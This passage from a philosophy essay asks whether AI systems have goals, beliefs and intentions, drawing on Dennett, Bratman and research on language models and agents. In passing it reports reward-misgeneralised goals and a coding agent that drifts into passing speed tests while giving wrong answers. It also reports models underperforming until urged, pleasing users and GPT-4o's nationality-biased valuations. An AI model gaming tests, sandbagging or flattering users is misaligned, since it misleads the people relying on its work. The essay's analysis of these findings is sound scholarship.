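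In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, Nanay (2006) argues that Dennett's biology doesn't support the comparison between programmers and natural selection. Some philosophers, following Elliott Sober, think that selection only eliminates. On their view, a cat has sharp teeth because an ancestor had a mutation and she inherited it, not because cats with blunter teeth died. This view is controversial, but Nanay has another argument that doesn't rely on it. An inventor's plan is enough to explain why a corkscrew's function is to open bottles. But to explain your heart's function by natural selection, we have to say that it is the same kind of organ as the earlier hearts that selection favoured. We can't classify hearts by shape, because a fish's heart looks different from yours and a malformed heart is still a heart. Shared descent doesn't work either, because an eagle's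 wings share their descent with the forelegs of an ancient amphibian. And if we classify hearts by function, we assume what we wanted to explain. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality derives from its programmer in a way that ours doesn't derive from natural selection, but adds that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

Dennett's main point may hold without the biology. Suppose we discovered that visitors from another planet had designed the first human beings to keep the soil fertile. These visitors, unlike genes, would have had a plan. But a mother's desire for her sick child to recover would still be her own. So even if someone designed a creature for a purpose, it does not follow that the creature's purposes are really the designer's.

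This leaves Searle's position largely intact. The mother had her desire before we learned about the visitors, and learning about them doesn't take it away, but the example can't show that a robot had a desire in the first place. If Searle is right that no program is enough for intentionality, the sleeper's robot lacks purposes of its own because of what it is made of and how it works, not because it had a designer.

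### Goals that nobody wrote down

Modern developers often don't write a machine's goals into it. In reinforcement learning, they choose only how to score its behaviour, and the machine may end up pursuing something other than what they scored.

Suppose engineers train the delivery robot in this way and reward it for arriving early. In the building where it trains, the quickest routes are always brightly lit. When it moves to a new building, it takes bright corridors even when a dark one would be quicker. It plans several turns ahead to reach them, and finds another bright route if someone blocks the first. If this robot has goals, one of them is to stay in the light. No engineer wrote that goal down or wanted the robot to have it, so the goal can't simply be the engineers' own.

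Berkich describes an even less direct method, in which a computer copies programs with random changes, discards the failures and copies the rest again. The resulting program may do its job well even though nobody knows how it works, and Berkich says that strictly speaking it has no programmer. Nanay likewise thinks it is easier to deny that a machine's intentionality is derived if the machine acquires skills without built-in routines.

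According to Dennett, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was created but could acquire it by learning from its environment. Davidson said something similar about a machine's words. Dennett raises a problem that he credits to Fodor. While a state is still acquiring its meaning, nothing can count as a mistake, but nothing marks the point at which this learning ends. Dennett adds that if learning can give a state its meaning during one animal's life, natural selection should be able to do the same over many generations. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and there is a good reason for what it does, though the chick is unaware of it.

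A tendency the designer didn't intend isn't necessarily a goal of the machine's own. A worn bearing might make the robot veer left, for example, without the robot *aiming* to go left. The preference for light is a better candidate for a goal because it guides the robot's planning and can compete with its other goals. It would play the same part if an engineer had written it in deliberately. So training can show that a goal didn't come from a designer, but the goal is the robot's because of how it works in the robot now.

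Some people think that a machine's aims belong to its users instead. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that we should see such machines as collaborating with the people who start and supervise them, since a self-driving car goes nowhere until somebody gives it a destination. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that a system may choose for itself while it is active even if it then goes dormant, like a hibernating animal. A drone that guarded a coastline for months and dealt with unforeseen threats would need very little prompting. Needing instructions also doesn't rule out intention, since a porter sent to the mail room still goes there intentionally.

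### Does a rational agent choose its own ends?

The delivery robot never chose to care about deliveries. Its designers or its training gave it that end, and it can only decide how to achieve it. On the Humean theory, this doesn't prevent it from acting rationally, since nobody reasons their way to their most basic desires.

Asking how anyone could choose all her ends leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the porter decides to care about punctuality because it will please her colleagues. She then already cares about pleasing them. If she chose that end as well, she did so either for the sake of another end or for no reason. This series of choices can't go back forever, so if rational action required an agent to have chosen every end for a reason, no human being would ever have acted rationally.

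List makes a similar point about free will. If free will required control over everything that shaped our personalities and preferences, nobody would have it, and a judge who required such control could never hold anyone responsible. List asks only whether a system is best explained as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does through those beliefs and desires.

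### Self-governance

Some kinds of agency require more than pursuing the ends one happens to have. A smoker who is trying to give up may light a cigarette because she wants one and believes there is one in the packet. She acts for a reason, but she wishes this desire didn't move her. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons are distinctive because they care about which desires they act on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a person identifies with a desire when she wants to have it and wants it to move her.

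David Velleman took this to reveal a flaw in explaining action by beliefs and desires. He argued that if an agent can disown any desire that moves her, a desire can cause her action without *her* taking part in it. He proposed that she can't disown the desire to act in accordance with reasons, and that this desire can play the part of the agent. Alfred Mele replied that desires don't deliberate or decide, so no desire could be the agent. In his view, the smoker takes part in lighting her cigarette, though in a defective way, and a theory of intentional action needn't also explain the best or most autonomous kinds of action.

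Bratman's account of self-governance could apply to machines. He thinks people have policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons when they deliberate. The smoker might have a policy of giving no weight to her craving. Such policies can count as her own stance because they last and help to organize her life over time, and she can re-examine and revise them.

A self-governing agent therefore has to choose among its ends, at least in the sense that it can consider an end it already has and give it less weight or reject it. It doesn't have to choose them all at once or from scratch. The delivery robot would need to be able to notice that its preference for light was making it late, ask whether that preference should count, and adopt a policy of ignoring it. It would also need something like Baker's robust first-person perspective, because it would have to treat the preference as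 its own. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* describes present AI systems as powerful and goal-directed but not clearly competent to govern themselves fully.

Even if a designer gave the robot its first policies, much as parents give children theirs, the robot could still govern itself if it could revise them. It would be different if someone else controlled the revisions. An engineer might let the robot act on its own beliefs and desires during the day, but reset its policies every night if they had led it to turn down a job. The robot might act rationally until evening, but the engineer would decide which of its ends it kept.

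## Do present AI systems have beliefs, desires and intentions?

The delivery robot is imaginary, so we can suppose it has whatever features an argument needs. With real systems, we have to look at how they work and what they do. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) asks whether a chatbot replies for a reason or just produces text. A reason here combines a desire with a belief. People ask questions, for example, because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may be able to tell them.

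The answer may depend on which system we mean. A bare language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that developers have trained further to give good replies. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely word and adding it to the text. A language agent uses a model like this to choose actions, and usually keeps its memories and plans in files.

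The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, which it revises in many stages using the words that came before. Researchers call these temporary numbers activations. The model's weights, which stay fixed after training, control the revisions.

### Reading a board from a model's activations

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein first ask whether a model's activations represent the world. They collect five conditions for representation from different theories, because philosophers disagree about what it requires, and argue that language models meet all five.

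1. The system's inner states carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. These states help to cause what the system does.
3. They take part in something like ordinary reasoning.
4. The relations between them mirror relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
5. They arose through a process of selection. Toads, for example, have states that respond to small, dark, moving things because such states helped their ancestors to catch flies.

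Their main example is an experiment that Li and colleagues published in 2023. Othello is a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. The model usually continued a game with a legal move. There are far too many positions for it to have memorised them all. Li and colleagues also chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, and the model did equally well in those games.

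To find out how the model did this, the researchers used probes. A probe is a much simpler program that receives only the model's activations and learns to predict some fact from them. These probes predicted whether a given square was black, white or empty. They were wrong about only 1.7% of squares, or roughly one per board, so the activations carried information about the board.

This doesn't yet show that the model used the information. The activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from that list. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations to represent a slightly different board. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when the predicted moves were illegal in the actual game, and this is the kind of evidence a representationalist needs.

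Researchers trained Othello-GPT only to predict the next move, and keeping track of the board was a good way to do it. The experiment therefore also answers the popular argument that language models can't represent the world because developers train them only to predict the next word.

### Larger models

Othello is a very simple world whose rules work rather like a grammar, allowing some moves and forbidding others, but researchers have found similar evidence in models that learned from ordinary text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe probes that can recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a model from Meta. In another experiment, researchers showed GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, grids of 0s containing a single 1, and told it in which direction the 1 lay. After examples that involved only north and east, it could answer questions about south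 and west. It could still answer when the researchers rotated all the directions, which suggests that it had learned how the directions relate to each other and not just which words go with which grids.

Shai and colleagues (2024) trained models on the output of a process whose state the models never observed directly. The models' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state, given the output so far. These probabilities are close to the degrees of confidence in decision theory, which an agent would need in order to choose actions by expected utility.

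A probe can find only what a researcher chooses to look for. Newer methods avoid this by splitting a model's activations into thousands of separate features and then finding what each one responds to. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how such features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. When a question required two facts, the model retrieved one and used it to reach the other. It also used the same features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and chose words in a particular language only at the end.

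Other findings are less favourable. Some models do well at a task even though their inner map of it is partly incoherent. Models have also shown a "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B may fail to answer that B is A. For example, it might say which town a certain woman is mayor of, but not who the mayor of that town is. Even Othello-GPT may choose its moves by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones.

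Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar inconsistency in models' judgements about people. A model that predicts someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock should also predict that she would pay £10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' answers were so far from this pattern that no single set of values for the person could reproduce them.

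These failures matter more to an interpretationist than ordinary ignorance does. Davidson thought that we identify a belief partly by its logical relations to other beliefs, so if a system often missed the simplest consequences of what it had learned, an interpreter would have little reason to say that it believed what it had learned. But people miss consequences too, and Goldstein and Levinstein think the conditions on representation can be met to different degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner meets some of them slightly, while language models meet them to a much higher degree.

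### Representing something without believing it

A reader of detective stories can represent Sherlock Holmes as living in Baker Street without believing that he did. Language models process a lot of fiction, lies and guesses, so a state that represents something may not be a belief that it is true. On a representationalist view, to count as a belief, the state must also play the role of one, which means the system must treat what the state represents as true.

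Models may mark some statements as true and others as false, and use this distinction in producing text. Two research groups reported in 2023 finding such a distinction in models' activations. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that these studies were flawed, and that the evidence does not yet settle whether models have beliefs in this sense.

Another objection starts from the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a person has a belief only if she can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it may seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its activations do change. If you tell a chatbot that the mail room has moved upstairs, it will send visitors upstairs for the rest of the conversation. The reply works for what the model currently represents, but not for what its weights store, which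 will be the same in the next conversation. A language agent can keep the new location for later conversations by writing it in a file and consulting the file.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that strong evidence shows language models represent the world. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, because nearly every theory also requires stable dispositions to act. Part of believing that the mail room is upstairs, for example, is being disposed to go upstairs if one wants to reach it. They expect the question to be easier for representationalists to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, whereas interpretationists have to find a pattern in its behavior.

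### Do models' choices form a stable ranking?

The best-known evidence about models' desires comes from choices between two outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented the outcomes in pairs to 23 models, mostly chatbots, and told each model to answer only "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model may tend to pick whichever option comes first.

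They then looked for a single scale of utility that would fit a model's choices. On their method, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some wavering. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If *x* has an average utility of 2, *y* has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If no assignment of numbers fits the choices well, the model has no stable ranking.

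Such a scale fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also counted circular preferences, like those in Davidson and Carlsmith's experiment. A model that chose at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. These models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, as decision theory requires.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny favouring one country's people over another's if asked directly. But the choices were hypothetical, so each answer is closer to a statement about what the model would prefer than to an action that brings the outcome about. They therefore reveal what the model really wants less clearly than people's actions sometimes reveal what they want, whatever they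 profess.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60% of the time, which is far better than chance when there are many options. However, the models only said what they would choose and did not have to act on it.

### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a model's choices come from a single ranking. They asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two radioactive isotopes lasted longer.

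Suppose a model has one ranking and wavers only at random. If it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time, because A is at least as far above C as B is. Nearly all the models broke this rule far more than random wavering could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

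Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model draws on several consistent rankings. For example, three committee members might rank their drinks as tea, coffee, water; coffee, water, tea; and water, tea, coffee. Two of them prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to water, and two prefer water to tea, so the committee's votes go in a circle even though each member is consistent. A model that adopted one member's ranking at random each time would produce the same circle.

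A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one ranking did, though the number needed varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for the runaway car but about three for the jokes. Some models also seemed to need several rankings for the populations of cities, where there is a right answer. It would be odd to explain this by several sets of values about city size, so a mixture of rankings is not by itself evidence of competing desires. It may come from something more general about how these models make comparisons. Chawla and colleagues say they are describing the pattern, not its mechanism.

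The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a single ranking can predict most of a model's choices even when the remaining errors have a pattern. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent, and Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small ones.

### Preferences that don't motivate

A model that wants an outcome should do something to bring it about when it can. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to rank outcomes for each of seven models, among them GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes included saving people of various nationalities and adopting various policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

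The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each was supposedly a competition entry, and the prompt stated that if it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Three other models compared an entry of each kind without knowing which was which.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of writing better, because their entries beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed how much the competition mattered and urged them to do well. They could also respond to consequences. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries they had written with no sponsor.

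On the Humean theory, this could mean that the models had no desire for the outcomes they chose, or that they had the desire but lacked a suitable belief. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor. Their reactions to harmful causes make that harder to defend, although training may have taught them to react to any mention of harm. The models evidently weren't doing their best until someone urged them to, so they were unlike a human translator who prefers one charity to another but translates equally well for both because she always does her best.

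The most natural conclusion is that picking "A" over "B" is poor evidence of desire, but the models may still want something. An interpretationist could say that they want to please the user, a goal that Goldstein and Levinstein suggest might explain a chatbot's varied behaviour. This would explain why urging worked and the sponsor's cause didn't. But the better entries were also longer and used rarer words, so training may simply have linked words like "important" with more elaborate writing. To separate these explanations, we would need to test whether the model finds the right means when pleasing the user requires something unusual, such as a very short and plain reply.

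### If the outcome were guaranteed anyway

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for what an agent intends by an action. The agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had that outcome been going to happen anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't water them if they were going to grow regardless, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to receive the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

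More exactly, an agent that chose an action *a* intended an outcome *o* if there was some other action *a′* such that

$$EU(a) \leq EU(a' \text{ with } o \text{ guaranteed}).$$

In the first example of the delivery robot, the long route took 6.6 minutes on average and the short corridor took 8, because of the greater risk of falling down the stairs. If we guarantee that the corridor is as safe as the long route, it takes only 2 + 0.01 × 60 = 2.6 minutes. So the robot took the long route to avoid a fall. The long route also wears out more of the carpet. If we guarantee that the carpet will wear out equally on both routes, the corridor still takes 8 minutes, so the robot didn't intend to wear out the carpet.

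An agent may have several reasons for an action, none of them sufficient on its own. Someone might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, but keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore allow us to guarantee a set of outcomes together, as long as no smaller set would do. This condition excludes effects that are not among her reasons, such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

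We seldom know a machine's utilities, but we can guarantee an outcome and see whether its behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues apply this test to programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. One program trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the character, this program still ran to the end, so it had never been trying to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end once it had the coin.

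The test has been applied to GPT-4, a model from 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this means GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help. But nobody thinks that a printed flow chart intends anything, and one with a box for each situation would give the same two answers.

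Another case is harder to explain in this way. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. Probably nobody had written a flow chart for this, and GPT-4 adjusted its means to its end.

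The test can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 notice what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. Telling a model that an outcome will happen can also change how it understands the request in many other ways.

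A thermostat also passes the behavioural version of the test, because it leaves the heating off if the room is going to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits best where a system adapts well to many different changes. They also distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future. Someone could pass their test every time without ever deciding anything in advance.

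### Do language agents keep plans?

A bare model can look ahead a little. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyming words became active before it began a line, and it then wrote a line that led to the rhyme. This resembles Davidson's case of someone who, while writing the "a" of "action", already intends to write the "c". A state that selects an end and guides the steps towards it has part of the role of an intention, but this one lasts for only one line of a poem.

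Language agents keep plans for longer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. It adds what it observes to a long list of memories, uses a language model to pick out the ones that matter, and draws general conclusions from them, such as conclusions about its relationships. Each day it writes a detailed plan to guide its actions, which it can revise in response to events.

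One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went around the town inviting everyone, asked them what they wanted to do there, and used their suggestions. The plan therefore lasted and led the agent to reason about means, as Bratman's theory requires. It also helped the agent coordinate with others.

It is less clear that these agents meet Bratman's norm of consistency. A Smallville agent has no compatibility filter like the one in Bratman and colleagues' 1988 design. The program includes the plan in the language model's prompt, and avoiding a conflicting appointment depends on whether the model's output reflects that plan. This needn't count against the agent, since no one has found a separate filter in people either, but it means that we have to test for consistency because we can't infer it from the design.

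Coding agents, which write and correct computer programs, have more demanding tasks. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, they divide a large task into smaller ones, often write out a plan, edit many files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent believes there is an error in a certain file and intends to correct it. McDermott would reply that a list isn't an intention merely because it is headed "Plan". We could test whether the list functions as an intention by changing it halfway through the task, much as Li and colleagues changed the activations of Othello-GPT. It does if the agent then follows the altered list and rearranges its other steps to suit it.

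Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, count planning and self-monitoring as one of seven capacities that make up agency, each of which a system can have in degrees. They note that people still set most of an AI agent's goals, and the agent chooses only the smaller goals along the way. Such an agent can still have intentions, like the porter sent to the mail room.

### Reconsidering and drifting

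Bratman's norm of stability concerns when to reopen a settled question, but an agent can also stop following a plan without reconsidering it. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent working on a long task gradually stops pursuing its original goal. For example, a coding agent told to make a program faster without changing its results might spend hours trying to pass speed tests, and end up with a program that passes them but gives wrong answers.

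An agent that changes course may be responding reasonably to something it learned, not drifting. For example, it might have discovered that the old results were wrong and stopped to ask what to do. To tell the difference, we could give a fresh copy of the agent the original instructions and a summary of everything the first one discovered. If the copy also stops to ask, the discovery probably explains the change. If it gets on with speeding up the program correctly, the first agent seems to have changed course because of its long history and not because of anything it learned.

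AI systems may have trouble keeping to a plan over long stretches. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that chatbots become less accurate in long conversations. Losing accuracy is not the same as changing goals, but an agent that misremembers its instructions will find it hard to keep to them. People also lose track of their intentions, as when Bratman's cyclist rides past the bookshop. It would count against attributing an intention if the agent never corrected itself when someone pointed out that it had strayed, or if it strayed so often that we couldn't use its plan to predict what it would do.

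### Do most theories favour language agents?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents like those in Smallville have beliefs and desires on most theories that philosophers hold. According to one popular group of theories, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The agent with the party fits this well. It believed what its list of memories contained, wanted the goals in its description, and acted accordingly. Interpretationism supports the same conclusion, because it is hard to see what besides beliefs and desires would connect the agent's separate conversations with everyone in town that day.

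The main exceptions are theories on which belief or desire involves conscious experience. On one such theory, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so the agents have no desires if they feel nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone might act from duty without any pleasure, and that we could recognise the beliefs and desires of visiting aliens before we knew whether they were conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks experience is only part of belief, so on his view an unconscious agent could still be a borderline case of a believer.

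This case is strongest under dispositional and interpretationist theories, but weaker under Davidson's own version of interpretationism, which also requires a history of learning from the world. The 2023 agents had a description of their past that someone else had written, and they observed their town only through sentences.

List, who also judges agency by what best explains a system's behaviour, points out that economics, history and the other human sciences treat people as agents, although every person consists of cells that have no thoughts. So the fact that an AI system consists of simple mechanical operations does not rule out its being an agent. List sets out conditions but does not claim that any current system meets them. He reports that another philosopher, Frank Martela, has argued that language agents meet similar conditions.

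### Inconsistency and role-play

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a question can change a chatbot's answer completely. Murray Shanahan and others have argued that this makes it hard to see the model as using various means to pursue one goal.

One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent. On this view, the agent that plays chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poem that the same model wrote for you in another conversation. Chawla and colleagues' results suggest a way to test this. If a model settles on one ranking at the start of a conversation, its choices within that conversation should be consistent, even if its choices across many conversations are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A). If its choices are also cyclic within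 one conversation, dividing the model into many agents won't remove the inconsistency.

Another reply is that the model has one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because, like people, it doesn't always say what it believes. But almost any answer could please somebody, so this explanation is useful only if it predicts which answer the model will give to which user.

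Goldstein and Levinstein add three worries about language agents. The first is that their goals come from users, but this worry also applies to an employee. The second is that they begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. This is not true of every agent, since a Smallville agent's memories carry over from day to day. The third, which is more serious, is that their behaviour results from several layers of training and instructions that may not be coherent as a whole. But Davidson thought that people's minds were partly divided too, and an agent that completes a long and difficult task can't be acting on conflicting goals all the time.

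Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we describe a chatbot as playing a role. An actor who plays Brutus says that Caesar must die, but he doesn't want anyone dead. Similarly, a chatbot that says it longs for freedom may only be playing the part of a machine in a story. This is a good reason not to take a chatbot's remarks about itself at face value. But we can say the actor is acting only because he has desires of his own, such as the desire to perform well. If a chatbot has no desires, it isn't literally playing a role, and "role-play" is a metaphor that needs explaining.

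The comparison with an actor also works less well for agents that do things. The actor's dagger is a prop, and he will put it down if a real fight breaks out. A coding agent that plays the part of an assistant who wants to tidy up a folder will really delete the files. If the role determines what the agent does in every situation, then it affects the agent's conduct just as a desire would, and an interpretationist would have no reason to call it a pretence.

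### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbots' words are literally meaningless but that people can sensibly treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought she and others were deluded. Mallory thinks she was more likely imagining that she was talking to a therapist, as a child might imagine that a doll is a baby.

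People can learn about the real world through make-believe. If someone tells you that a town lies on the arch of the Italian boot, you learn where it is without believing that Italy is a boot. Mallory thinks you can learn the capital of Burkina Faso from a digital assistant in the same way, without believing that it has told you anything.

Mallory's argument doesn't establish that the same is true of beliefs and desires. It doesn't show, for example, that a chatbot wants to help only in the sense that Holmes lived in Baker Street. One of his reasons for thinking chatbots' words are meaningless is that chatbots rarely have anything like beliefs or intentions, so it would be circular to argue from the meaninglessness of their words that they have none. He also treats whether a neural network contains representations as a separate question. A parrot's brain may represent many things even if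 the parrot means nothing by its words. Fictionalism about what chatbots write is therefore compatible with everything researchers have found in their activations.

Freire and colleagues give a different reason for caution, which is that people readily see minds where there are none. Participants in a famous experiment described moving triangles and circles as chasing and fearing each other. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to see a mind behind fluent language, much as we see faces in clouds, "linguistic pareidolia". The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that newer chatbots differ from ELIZA because they still give the impression of a mind after long conversations, whereas with ELIZA that impression soon fades. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance might only make the illusion stronger.

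This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on the impression a chatbot makes. It has less force against an experiment in which changing an activation changes a model's prediction, because that result doesn't depend on how the model's words strike anyone. It also has limited force against the interpretationist. Seeing a face in a cloud doesn't help us predict what the cloud will do. If we can predict which file a coding agent will open next, and what it will do when the test fails, by treating it as having beliefs and a plan, pareidolia doesn't explain that success.
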